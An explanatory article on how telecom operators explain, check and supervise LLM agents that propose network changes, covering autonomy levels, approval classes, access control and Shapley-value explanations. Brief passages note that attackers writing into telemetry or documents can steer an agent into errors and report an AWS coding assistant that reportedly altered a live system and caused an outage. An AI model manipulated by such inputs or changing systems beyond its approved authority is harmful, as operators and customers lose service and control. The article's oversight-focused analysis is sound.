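# Explaining, checking and supervising the decisions of large language models in telecommunications network management

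## What language models do in network management, and how their decisions can go wrong

Network management keeps a telecommunications network running and matched to demand. It includes monitoring equipment, finding faults, planning capacity and changing settings. Operators have automated parts of this work for decades, first with alarms and scripts, and later with software controllers and statistical models. In the 2020s they began to add large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate text, including code and device configurations. An engineer can ask an LLM in ordinary language why calls are dropping in one district and get a diagnosis, or tell it to save energy overnight and get a draft set of commands.

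Operators are widening this use while keeping control of the network. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wants to move from separate automation projects towards increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes. AT&T and T-Mobile are also giving AI more to do while their engineers stay involved, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026). Whether human involvement protects customers depends on which of the model's errors a person or a checking program can catch, which in turn depends on how the model is connected to the network.

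### The network and the systems that manage it

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network closest to the customer. It consists of base stations, whose antennas exchange signals with phones, and the controllers that coordinate them. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas its antennas cover, and transmits on one or more carriers, which are blocks of radio spectrum. Low-frequency carriers reach far and provide coverage, while higher-frequency carriers add capacity where many people use the network at once. The transport network of fibre, microwave links and routers moves traffic from the base stations to the core network, which authenticates subscribers, tracks roughly where each phone is, sets up calls and data sessions, and connects them to the internet and to other operators. Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*,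 count the edge and cloud sites that run software close to users as a fourth domain.

In a satellite network, the satellites do much of the work that base stations do in a mobile network. Each satellite aims beams at the ground, and the terminals under a beam share its capacity much as phones share a cell's. Ground stations connect the satellites to the core network and the internet, and the operator's control centre sends commands to the satellites through the same stations. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, while a low-orbit satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so it serves a region only briefly before handing over to the next satellite.

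Operators run this equipment through network management systems, which collect telemetry (the measurements, alarms and logs that the equipment reports) and send configurations to devices. They use the telemetry to calculate key performance indicators (KPIs) such as the dropped-call rate. Operations support systems hold the equipment inventory, trouble tickets, work orders and records of customers' services.

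NETCONF is a standard protocol that management systems use to read and change a device's configuration. YANG is the language in which vendors and standards bodies define which settings a configuration can contain, and the type and limits of each setting's value. If a YANG model declares that transmit power is a number between 0 and 46, a NETCONF message that sets it to "high" fails validation, but one that sets it to 3 passes whether or not 3 is a sensible power for that base station.

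### From a request to a proposal

An LLM agent is a language model embedded in software that lets it retrieve data, call tools and plan several steps towards a goal. In an invented example, an operator has 40 cells in a city, each with a coverage carrier and a capacity carrier. At night the capacity carriers draw power although hardly anyone needs them. An engineer asks the agent to save energy overnight without harming service. This request is called an intent because it states what the network should achieve but not the commands to achieve it.

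The agent first needs to know how busy the cells are. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) points out that telemetry arriving over NETCONF usually lacks field descriptions and vendor-specific context, so a general-purpose model can easily misread it. The paper, a working document for an internet research group and not a standard, describes a layer of software between the network management system and the model. This layer looks up the matching YANG model and device manual, removes redundant formatting, and labels each value with a description and its place in the YANG tree. For example, a bare "11" might be labelled as the percentage of radio capacity in use on a named cell.

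Next, the agent's software searches the operator's own documents, such as device manuals and operating procedures, and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it gives the model local knowledge that it did not learn in training.

The agent can also call tools. The model writes a structured request, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Cui and colleagues give the examples of Python scripts, optimisation solvers and Batfish, a program that analyses network configurations. After several rounds, the agent in the example produces its draft, which switches off the capacity carrier on 12 of the 40 cells from 01:00 to 05:00. In Cui and colleagues' design, the configuration comes with a confidence score and a structured rationale.

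The model has worked only with what it learned in training and the information the software gave it about the city that night.

### Proposals and the authority to commit them

An agent's draft does not itself change the network. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey written partly at Nokia Bell Labs, builds its account of the field on this point. It calls the draft a proposal artifact, meaning an output that people or programs can inspect before it is acted on, such as a diagnosis, a configuration change or a rollout plan. Commit authority is the right to approve a proposal for use on the live network. Governed execution follows approval and consists of validation and authorisation, applying the change through the operator's established control systems, and then monitoring, rollback if necessary, and record-keeping.

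The distinction matters because a system's skill is separate from its authority to act. A model may reason well about faults across the whole network but have no permission to change anything, while a simple controller may act on its own thousands of times a day within a narrow domain that its engineers have thoroughly verified. A better diagnosis alone therefore does not justify letting the model apply the remedy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not yet support giving LLM agents direct, end-to-end authority over operational networks. In choosing a level of autonomy, an operator decides how much authority short of that to delegate, and for which changes.

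They sort existing systems into three patterns according to where the model's work stops.

In the simplest pattern, the model is an assistant that only answers an operator's questions or drafts something for the operator to review. NetAssistant, which engineers use to diagnose faults in data-centre networks, translates a question into a predefined diagnostic workflow and returns the results. BiAn, which Alibaba Cloud uses in production, analyses monitoring data, scores the devices that might have failed and returns a ranked list with explanations. Other assistants write configurations or translate them from one vendor's format to another's. Their output is closer to a live change than a diagnosis is, but the operator still has to check and approve it.

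Workflow agents carry out procedures. They break a request into ordered steps, run diagnostics, update tickets and perform operations that the surrounding process has already authorised, but they cannot extend their own permissions. The best-documented case is Confucius, which has had two years of production use and more than 60 applications. It builds workflows from existing procedures and tools, and verifies a workflow before any step that may change the network. OSS-GPT, a research prototype, plans sequences of calls to support systems but waits for a human to validate any call that creates, updates or deletes a service.

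The remaining pattern keeps execution inside a conventional controller, solver or compiler and uses the model to write the objective. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Next-Generation Wireless Network Management*, describe the form such an objective takes: maximise or minimise some quantity over a set of discrete choices, subject to constraints. A much simplified version for the energy example would let xᵢ be 1 if cell i keeps its capacity carrier on and 0 if it does not. With Pᵢ for the power that carrier draws, Lᵢ for the traffic expected in the cell, Bᵢ for what the coverage carrier can handle and Kᵢ for what the capacity carrier adds, the task reads:

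minimise Σ Pᵢxᵢ, subject to Lᵢ ≤ Bᵢ + Kᵢxᵢ for each of the 40 cells.

A solver finds the lowest-power plan that meets every constraint it is given, but it can't add a constraint that the language model left out. If one cell must keep its carrier on for a reason unrelated to traffic and nobody has written that down, the solver could return a plan that switches the carrier off and still meets every stated constraint. IntentOpt, a benchmark for this kind of work, tests whether a model's formulation matches the requested objective and runs correctly, since a plausible formulation can fail either test.

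Of the three patterns, Zhang and colleagues find production reports mainly for diagnostic assistants and workflow agents, while model-written objectives are still largely confined to benchmarks and prototypes. NetAssistant and BiAn also come from data-centre and cloud networks, which have no radio network, so their results apply only partly to mobile operators.

### Fast and slow control loops

Some network decisions must be made too quickly for a language model. A 5G base station decides which phone may use which slice of spectrum about once a millisecond or faster. An LLM generates its answer piece by piece, typically over seconds, and neither the duration nor the content of the answer is fixed in advance. Engineers need a guarantee that a controller working at the base station's speed will always answer in time and that its corrections will not make the network oscillate. Zhang and colleagues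 therefore leave such control to deterministic controllers, compact learned policies or optimisation methods whose timing and stability engineers can bound, and use LLMs for slower, supervisory work.

O-RAN, an industry initiative for open radio networks, already divides radio control between two controllers, as Ameur and colleagues explain. One handles control loops that run in under a second, and the other handles slower, policy-driven loops. An agent that proposes an overnight energy plan fits the slower controller, because it sets the conditions under which the fast loops work and leaves the millisecond decisions to them.

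Satellite networks divide the work in the same way, but with less time to spare. In a second invented example, an agent at a satellite operator finds demand rising in one region and falling in its neighbour, and proposes moving 20% of a satellite's beam capacity from the quieter region to the busier one for the next pass. Fast schedulers still decide which terminal transmits when; the proposal only changes the capacity they have to share out. Approval is of little use after the pass has begun, and unless other satellites can relay commands, the operator may be unable to correct a mistake until the satellite next comes into view of a ground station.

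### Six kinds of error

A recommendation can be syntactically valid but unsafe to apply. According to Cui and colleagues, this usually happens because the model used old telemetry, misread a local policy, had the wrong services in scope, or did not account for a maintenance window or business constraint. They also describe cruder failures, such as references to nonexistent interfaces and parameters in the wrong unit. The table sorts these problems into six classes, with invented examples from the energy-saving proposal.

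| Class of error | Example | Where the correcting fact is |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The draft gives the start time as "1 at night" where the device expects a formatted timestamp. | The YANG model |
| Invented parameter | The draft switches on a "deep night mode" that this vendor's base stations do not have. | The YANG model or the equipment inventory |
| Stale telemetry | The traffic figures are a week old and predate a festival that now fills two of the cells until 03:00. | The timestamp on the measurements |
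| Wrong scope | The command addresses the whole group of 40 cells instead of the 12 that the agent selected. | The list of cells that the command would reach |
| Conflict with a standing policy | The operator requires two active carriers at all hours along the railway, and one of the 12 cells covers the station. | The operator's policy records |
| Ignorance of facts outside the data | One of the 12 cells covers a hospital whose backup site is under maintenance that night. | A maintenance plan, or an engineer's memory |

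A program can catch malformed output, and most invented parameters, by comparing the draft with the YANG models and the inventory. Wrong units are harder to catch. If a field counts minutes and the model enters 4 for a four-hour switch-off, the value is valid, but the carriers come back on after four minutes. Stale telemetry, wrong scope and policy conflicts all produce commands that the equipment will accept, so checking for them also requires the age of the data, the list of affected cells or the policy. How often models make the mechanical errors has to be measured. An attacker who can write into the telemetry or the documents may also be able to cause any of these six errors deliberately.

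The hospital is the hardest case. If its cell fails or runs short of capacity, phones there normally fall back on a neighbouring site, but a crew will take that site off the air on the night in question. The agent drafts its proposal in the afternoon, before the work starts, so telemetry correctly shows the backup site as healthy. The traffic figures also correctly show that the hospital's cell is nearly idle on most nights. Both measurements support switching off the capacity carrier. But if a major accident filled the emergency department at 02:00, staff, patients and relatives would have to share one coverage carrier, with no neighbouring site to fall back on.

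An operator should connect the maintenance calendar to the agent, but that closes only one gap. Cui and colleagues name similar gaps, including exceptions for particular customers, escalation procedures and the local tolerance for risk. Someone has to anticipate each one and keep the record current. Even when facts are recorded, the agent may fail to connect them. Zhang and colleagues note that records from different parts of a network often differ in their timestamps, naming conventions and level of detail, and that a system can look competent when local evidence is plentiful but fail when the relevant cause lies in another domain. If a crew books its work under a site's street address but the radio systems identify the site by number, the agent is about as likely to miss the work as if nobody had recorded it. Largely for these reasons, Cui and colleagues treat human review as a necessary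 part of their design.

### What one configuration error can do

The outage at AT&T Mobility on 22 February 2024 shows how widely a single bad change can affect a network. An employee's mistake directly caused the outage, and no language model was to blame. This account follows the detailed reconstruction by the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

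At 2:42 in the morning, during routine maintenance, an employee added a new, misconfigured element to the live network to expand its functions and capacity. Downstream equipment had no controls against that error and passed it on. The network then entered "protect mode", as designed for such an emergency, which cut the connections between the radio towers and the systems that process voice and 5G data. By 2:45 every device had lost those services. The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices in all 50 states and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres failed.

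AT&T took close to two hours to undo the change, but undoing its effects took at least twelve, because all the disconnected devices tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some emergency calls kept failing after that. This matters to anyone who counts on rollback to make a risky change acceptable, because customers can remain without service long after the old configuration is restored.

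AT&T's procedures required a peer review of the new element's configuration, but none took place. The FCC found that adequate peer review should have stopped the change. Laboratory tests had also missed the misconfiguration and its possible effect on the wider network. Any testing after installation failed to identify the faulty behaviour, which began within three minutes. One employee had misconfigured the element and another had loaded the change, and AT&T lacked sufficient controls to ensure that changes were approved before loading. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a person could exercise commit authority over a proposal that nobody had approved. AT&T has since adopted procedures that bar maintenance work until the required reviews are confirmed complete.

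The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers...* (2024), a public notice on network reliability from that November, lists industry practices that could have prevented or limited the outage. They include a documented back-out plan, trials in a test environment that simulates the target network and its load, and verification before and after a complex change. All had existed for almost a decade or more. An LLM agent that drafts configurations would submit its proposals through the same change process, probably in greater numbers, and a review step that a hurried employee can skip would protect against the agent's mistakes no better than it did against a colleague's.

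A brief search of news coverage and the wider web found no telecom outage publicly attributed to an LLM agent. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, partly because the outage reports that US carriers file with the FCC are presumed confidential. The nearest case comes from cloud computing, where errors involving Amazon Web Services' own AI tools reportedly caused at least two outages in December 2025, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools amid global agentic AI debate* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story based on people familiar with the matter. The most serious lasted about 13 hours and came after engineers reportedly let a coding assistant called Kiro alter a system that customers relied on. If that account is right, the engineers had given the tool authority to commit changes as well as draft them.

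## Deciding what the model may do without approval

A telecom operator has to decide how much authority each agent on its network has to make changes without approval. It can set this separately for each kind of action, for example by requiring an agent to ask before switching off a carrier but not before reading a traffic counter. The industry usually discusses this choice in terms of autonomy levels.

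### The six autonomy levels

The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, divides network operation into five tasks: carrying out actions (execution), observing the network (awareness), finding causes (analysis), choosing what to do (decision) and setting goals (intent). For each level of autonomy, it assigns every task to people, the system or both.

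| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

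Each level below Level 5 applies to a particular scenario, meaning one operational process in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. An operator can therefore be at Level 4 in one scenario and Level 2 in another.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for supervision. At Level 3, the agent in the energy example might draft the overnight plan for an engineer to approve. At Level 4, the agent would choose and apply the plan, and the engineer would only help to set the goal. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a guide from NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, calls the first arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person has a role inside the automated process, typically approving an action before it happens. It calls the second "human on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself and a person steps in only in exceptional circumstances.

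Even at Level 4, TM Forum's target for fault management requires manual review of certain automatic repairs. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from 3GPP, the main standards body for mobile networks, contains the same division of tasks and adds that, at every level, a decision reviewed by a person overrides the system's. It does not specify how people and the system share a task marked "both", so two operators could report Level 3 for the same scenario even if one requires human approval for every change and the other only for large ones.

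Most operators are at Level 2 or 3, according to NGMN, and Level 4 is their next target. Surveys broadly agree. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study with TM Forum, reports an average level of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4 and 22% expecting to reach it within three years. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* puts 88% of organisations between Levels 1 and 3. These figures are self-ratings collected by companies that sell automation. The levels also describe how work is divided between people and machines, not the technology used, so a Level 4 system need not contain a language model.

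### Sorting actions into classes

An operator needs a rule that is finer than a level and can be applied to each kind of action. Cui and colleagues list when to require a second approval as an open research question. The procedure below is one reasonable way to decide, not an industry standard. It sorts actions into five classes: read only, automatic within limits, approval by one person, approval by two people, and forbidden. The operator asks six questions about the action and chooses the strictest class that any answer requires.

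1. Does it change anything? Fetching measurements or running an analysis is read only, unless the query itself could overload equipment.
2. Could it weaken the controls on the agent, or remove a service that customers must never lose? The operator forbids the agent to change its own permissions, switch off logging or disable emergency calls. Engineers can still make such changes through the ordinary process.
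3. What is the affected scope? The operator counts the cells, links, services and customers that the change could harm if it is wrong, including those in other parts of the network.
4. How long would recovery take? The clock stops when customers have service again, which in the AT&T outage was many hours after engineers had undone the change.
5. How much time is there before the action becomes useless? A shortage of time never justifies a weaker class. If the required approver can't answer in time, the network keeps its present settings or follows a response that people approved in advance.
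6. How new is it? A kind of change that the agent has not made before, or has made only on other equipment, needs at least one person's approval.

Legal duties can make the class stricter. The table applies the procedure to the energy example, with invented thresholds.

| Class | Typical conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Nothing in the network changes. | Fetching a week of traffic figures for the 40 cells |
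| Automatic within limits | Few customers are at risk, service would return within minutes, and the agent has a good record. | Switching a capacity carrier back on when traffic rises |
| Approval by one person | A district is at risk, recovery could take up to an hour, or the change is new. | Switching off the capacity carrier on 12 ordinary cells for the first time |
| Approval by two people | A critical site or shared system is at risk, or recovery could take hours. | Switching off the capacity carrier at the hospital |
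| Forbidden | The change would weaken the agent's controls or cut off emergency calls. | Switching off both carriers on a cell with no neighbour to take over |

The agent's plan for 12 cells included the hospital's cell, so the whole plan needs two approvals unless the agent drops that cell. Applying this rule requires only a list of critical sites. The rule works even if nobody has told the agent about the maintenance at the backup site, and it gives both approvers a reason to ask about the backup.

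The satellite proposal, which moves 20% of beam capacity for the next pass, puts every terminal in the quieter region at risk. Two people should approve it if the new split stays in force until someone sends another command, because a mistake could last for hours. If the command expires at the end of the pass, one person is enough, since the harm lasts minutes.

### When a review is worth its cost

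For small, reversible changes, the choice between automatic action and one person's approval is partly economic. Let p be the probability that a proposal is wrong, L the average loss when a wrong proposal goes live, d the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review, including delay. Without review, the expected loss per proposal is p × L. With review, it is p × L × (1 − d) + c. Review therefore pays if

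p × L × d > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the energy agent's plan is wrong on 2% of nights, a wrong plan costs €5,000, a reviewer catches 60% of wrong plans and a review costs €20. Each review then saves 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.6 = €60 on average, three times its cost. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, a review would save €15 on average, less than it costs. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (L × d) = 20 ÷ (5,000 × 0.6), or about 0.67%.

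The operator rarely knows p. Under the statistical "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.67%, the operator would need about 450 faultless nights. It can't reach that number sooner by counting each of the 12 cells as a trial, because one stale data feed would spoil the plan for all 12.

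Rare catastrophes distort the calculation more. Suppose one wrong plan in 1,000 costs €50 million because it blocks emergency calls during a disaster. The average loss, L, is then about €55,000, and at an error rate of 0.5% a review saves €165 a night instead of €15. An operator that had seen ten errors, all ordinary, would have estimated L at €5,000 and abolished the review. Money is also a poor measure of deaths. The rule is therefore safe only where the operator has already limited the worst outcome, for example by restricting how many cells the agent can change. Plans that could do more damage should still need approval, whatever the result of the calculation.

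A low d can mislead in the same direction. If hurried reviewers catch only 10% of errors, a review in the original example saves €10, which is less than it costs. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the remedy is to improve the review rather than skip it.

### Enforcing the limits

The operator has to enforce limits on the model in software that the agent cannot change. If a limit exists only in the model's instructions, the model may misread it or an attacker may override it.

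Enforcement starts with identity. NGMN recommends that each agent have a narrow role and its own provable identity, which stays the same throughout its working life. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent receives only the rights its task requires. NGMN also recommends granting access just in time and letting it expire on a timer, so that no permission outlasts the activity. Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide on its own?* (2026) similarly argues that identity, access rights and human approval must be in place from the start when agents are used in business processes.

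In the energy example, the agent could be barred from changing anything until an engineer approves the plan. The access system would then issue a credential for the 12 named carriers, valid from 00:55 to 05:30. If the credential expired at 05:00, the agent might be unable to switch the carriers back on. An agent that uses an engineer's login has all of that engineer's rights, and the logs cannot show which of the two made a change.

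For equipment that uses NETCONF, Cui and colleagues propose to apply an existing standard, the NETCONF Access Control Model, to agents. It has four main parts:

- Each agent is a separate user with a unique name.
- Users belong to groups, and an agent can be in several.
- Operations are the things a user might do to a setting: create, read, update, delete or execute.
- Rules permit or deny particular operations on particular content.

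An operator might put the energy agent in a group called "night-energy" with three rules, in this order. The agent may read traffic counters. It may update the on/off setting of the capacity carrier on 38 of the 40 cells, excluding those for the hospital and the railway station. It may do nothing else. The equipment applies the first rule that matches a request, so it rejects a command to switch off a coverage carrier, whatever rationale the agent gives.

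These rules depend only on the user, the operation and the setting. Limits based on how many carriers are already off, the time of night or the traffic need a separate policy engine. NGMN places one between a safety check on incoming requests and another on commands going out to the live network. Agents often act through a central controller that logs in to the equipment under its own account. The equipment then applies the controller's permissions, which may cover the whole network, so the controller has to enforce the agent's narrower ones.

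In Cui and colleagues' design, the software checks permissions before a person sees the agent's proposal, and a feedback module returns refusals to the agent with hints for correction. This saves reviewers' time, but the operator should count the refusals, because an agent that keeps trying to change forbidden settings may be malfunctioning, or someone may have manipulated it.

### Approving policies when people are too slow

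No one can approve every action of a fast controller. According to NGMN, each cycle of near-real-time radio optimisation takes between 10 milliseconds and one second. A controller that adjusts each of 40 cells once a second from 01:00 to 05:00 makes 576,000 decisions. People can instead approve the policy that governs these decisions, which sets the objective, the permitted range of each setting, and the conditions under which the controller must stop and call an engineer. NGMN describes Level 4 radio optimisation this way, with people defining goals and policies and handling exceptions.

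A policy needs stricter review than any single action taken under it. If the controller makes 576,000 decisions in a night and gets one in 100,000 wrong, it makes about six mistakes, but a wrong threshold in the policy can make every decision wrong. The operator should therefore classify the policy by everything it can affect while it is in force, and give it an expiry date.

Agents can also conflict even when each acts within its own limits. For example, an energy agent may switch off carriers to which a performance agent is moving traffic. NGMN would let agents settle minor conflicts among themselves, but would refer cross-domain or high-risk ones to a coordinating agent or an agreed governance process, and escalate them to engineers when necessary.

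Limited contact with the ground makes satellites harder to supervise. A satellite 550 km up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above the horizon of any one ground station for at most about 12 minutes. Because the Earth turns, the next orbit may miss that station. Extra stations or relays between satellites can lengthen contact or make it continuous. Unless contact is continuous, a person on the loop can intervene only during the contact window. Receiving telemetry through someone else's station doesn't help them intervene if they can't send commands back through it.

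If contact in the satellite example lasts eight minutes and a careful approval takes ten, the approval must be finished before contact begins. Otherwise, the satellite keeps its current split. The operator could also approve a policy in advance that lets the agent move up to 5% of capacity per pass but never change the reserve for emergency and aviation users. A larger shift, such as 20%, would still need a person's approval.

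### Widening an agent's authority

NGMN recommends introducing autonomy in phases. A system capable of Level 4 first runs under human supervision, in effect at Level 3, or on a small part of the network. The operator extends the system's authority as trust in it grows. NGMN suggests scoring agents on measures such as decision accuracy, the success rate of their changes and false positives. The operator can then give more responsibility to agents that consistently perform well.

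Withholding authority also has drawbacks. Human oversight of major decisions delays repairs, as NGMN notes, and engineers make mistakes too. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during changes, but gives no figure. A fair test therefore compares the agent with the engineers who now do the work, on the same kinds of change.

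The operator might extend the energy agent's authority in phases, based on its record in each. At first, the agent only proposes a plan for each night, and engineers make their own. The operator compares the two plans and records the reason for every difference. Once the differences are few and harmless, the agent's plans go to an engineer for approval. Before dropping that approval, the operator should have a record of several hundred nights in which reviewers found nothing to correct and later checks found nothing they had missed. The first automatic changes should cover two or three cells, and the operator should add more only after the agent has handled festivals, storms and maintenance.

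A model can have a good record despite making bad decisions. Switching off the hospital's capacity carrier, for example, would look like a success on every night without a major accident. The operator has to judge each plan by the facts available at the time or discovered later, and count the hospital decision as an error even though no call failed. An approval without corrections also proves little if reviewers approve everything. Planting known errors among the proposals would measure how many the reviewers catch and so give a value for d.

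The operator needs separate records for each class of action rather than a single score per agent, because ten thousand successful small changes do not show that an agent can handle a large one. These records can also become outdated. NGMN warns that an agent that learns in service may no longer pass a certification it once passed, and replacing the underlying model raises the same problem. After such a change, the agent should return to supervised work until it has a new record. The industry has no agreed scheme for any of this. NGMN lists the graduation of agents to greater responsibility among the gaps in current frameworks, and describes trust metrics and certification as still under debate.

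### What operators let agents do in 2026

Few operators let language-model agents change live networks by themselves. The AI-Native Telco Index, which covers 56 operators (TelecomTV, *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*), found few genuinely agentic systems in production (Pearce, 2026, *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*). In November, *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) described agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, while execution without human intervention remained a longer-term ambition. In TM Forum's survey of 80 companies, most respondents were still planning to introduce agents into network operations.

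Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most operators. Its RAN Guardian, built with Google's Gemini models, uses a group of agents to prepare the mobile network for crowds. According to Geelen, writing for the company, one agent searches public sources for upcoming events, another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the traffic and recommends measures, and a third carries them out by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations. RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom details AI strategy at MWC 2026* (2026) reports that the company has used this approach at large events and Christmas markets in Germany. According to company figures relayed in TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026), the system identified 237,000 events in roughly the first two months of 2026 and cut the time needed to manage major events from hours to around a minute. These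 figures do not show how often the agents changed the network without approval.

The limits Deutsche Telekom has stated for its agents resemble those in the class of automatic action within limits. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) reports that Ahmed Hafez, a senior vice president at the company, told a 2025 forum that agents could decide on most actions. They choose from a finite list of safe actions and log the results, while a human team reviews what they do and can stop them at any point. The article does not name the actions on the list. Human approval for critical changes, which Tomás reported in October 2026, would fit the same scheme. MINDR, a broader system to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks, had passed the company's tests by March 2026, when its deployment was still planned for later that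 year.

Orange chooses a level of automation for each part of its network. Roberto Kung, a senior vice president at Orange, told IBM in 2025 that it "doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere". Orange's example of Level 4 is SD-WAN, a service that links a company's sites through software-controlled connections and lets the customer make changes directly. Kung's account does not show what authority, if any, Orange gives to language models.

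Telefónica has 12 Level 4 uses in live operation, according to TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases*, but that figure too describes automation in general. Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* describes a completed proof of concept at its German subsidiary, in which agents draw up 5G network slices (virtual networks tailored to particular services).

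The Finnish operator Elisa told Ericsson in an interview that it had been automating its networks for 15 years, so much of that work predates LLM agents. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks* describes Elisa's plans for newer agents that would diagnose problems and take corrective action across the network.

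## Explaining why the model proposed a change

An engineer who has to approve the overnight energy plan will want to know why the agent proposed it. "Why" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of answer. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer in the energy example |
|---|---|---|
| Which evidence did the agent use? | Cited evidence | Traffic reports for the last seven nights, fetched at 15:10 |
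| Which factor mattered most? | Feature attribution | In the congestion forecast for cell 8, load counted for twice as much as interference. |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Counterfactual forecast | The 12 capacity carriers use another 24 kWh, and customers notice nothing. |
| Why this action and not another? | Contrastive explanation | Cell 8 keeps its capacity carrier because its coverage carrier could not handle the expected traffic alone. |

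People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. For example, a list of reports does not show whether any of them affected the plan.

### Evidence, forecasts and comparisons

Cited evidence is the easiest of the four to get right, because the software around the model can compile the list from its own log. Cui and colleagues recommend recording the identifier, version, timestamp and scope of every document the agent retrieves. The list proves only that the model received these documents, but it also helps engineers notice what is missing. An engineer who sees traffic reports and a base-station manual on the list, but no maintenance calendar, has reason to check for maintenance at the hospital's backup site.

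When several agents share a network, the evidence for one decision may not explain what customers experience. *Context Graph* (2026) gives an example in which one application raises the priority of urgent traffic across the network while another increases transmit power on a single cell, and an alert then appears. The policies, measurements and decisions are all recorded, but nothing connects them to the alert. The paper proposes a graph that links them into a chain an operator can query, without examining the neural network inside any application. The chain narrows the search to candidate causes, but an engineer still has to establish which of them was responsible.

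A counterfactual forecast estimates what would happen without the proposed action. In Cui and colleagues' design, the engineer might see that packet loss will rise by a certain percentage within a certain time unless someone intervenes. Without the energy plan, the operator wastes only 24 kWh if each of the 12 carriers draws half a kilowatt for four hours, so the engineer can reject the plan or ask for more evidence without harming anyone. The satellite operator has more reason to act, because without the proposed shift of capacity, terminals in the busy region might get 6 Mbit/s each during the next pass instead of 10.

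These forecasts should come from a traffic model or a simulation, because a number the LLM makes up has no calculation behind it. The operator can check a forecast of what will happen without a change only if the change is not made. Rejected proposals are therefore worth following up, as are the plans an agent draws up during a trial in which engineers make the decisions.

For a contrastive explanation, the engineer names an alternative and asks what would be different. This works well when a solver chose the plan, because the engineer can force the alternative and run the solver again. Suppose traffic in cell 8 is forecast to reach 130 Mbit/s and the cell's coverage carrier can handle 110 Mbit/s. If the engineer forces the cell's capacity carrier off, the solver reports a shortfall of 20 Mbit/s. Forcing the hospital's capacity carrier to stay on breaks no constraint and adds 2 kWh to the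 night's consumption. The second result is useful even to an engineer who knows nothing about the maintenance work, because it shows how little energy saving the operator would give up by leaving the hospital out of the plan.

If the LLM picked the cells without a solver, the engineer can still ask it to compare the two plans, but the answer is only more generated text. Running both plans through the same forecasting tool is better.

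### Dividing a forecast among its factors

Feature attribution applies to numerical models that turn a set of measurements into a prediction. The most common method in networking uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. Applied to a model, they divide the inputs' combined effect on the output among the individual inputs.

Let n be the number of factors and v(S) the model's output when only the factors in the set S are present. The Shapley value of factor i is

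φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. In words, one adds the factors one at a time, notes how much the output changes when i joins, and averages that change over all possible orders.

Suppose the energy agent consults a model that scores the risk of congestion in a cell. With neither high load nor interference, its output is 0.2. Load alone gives 0.5, interference alone gives 0.3, and the two together give 0.8. There are only two orders in which to add the factors, so each counts for half:

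- Load: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4
- Interference: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2

The values add up to 0.6, which is exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.8. This property makes them attractive, but they do not show how load and interference interact. Load alone adds 0.3 and interference alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. Removing the interference would therefore lower the score by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, although an engineer who sees a value of 0.2 for interference might expect a fall of only 0.2.

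The calculation is more complicated for real models. They need a value for every input, so the software has to fill in any "absent" factor, usually with values from other records, and the result depends on which records it uses. The number of sets also doubles with each extra factor, from 4,096 for 12 factors to more than a billion for 30. SHAP, the standard family of methods for this calculation, uses approximations and shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

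A Shapley value explains the congestion model that the LLM consulted, but not the LLM itself. The LLM may have received the score of 0.8 and ignored it, and no breakdown of the score would reveal that. The breakdown also does not show that the score is right. If the congestion model forecasts a festival week badly because the engineers trained it on weeks without a festival, SHAP will still divide that forecast among the input features.

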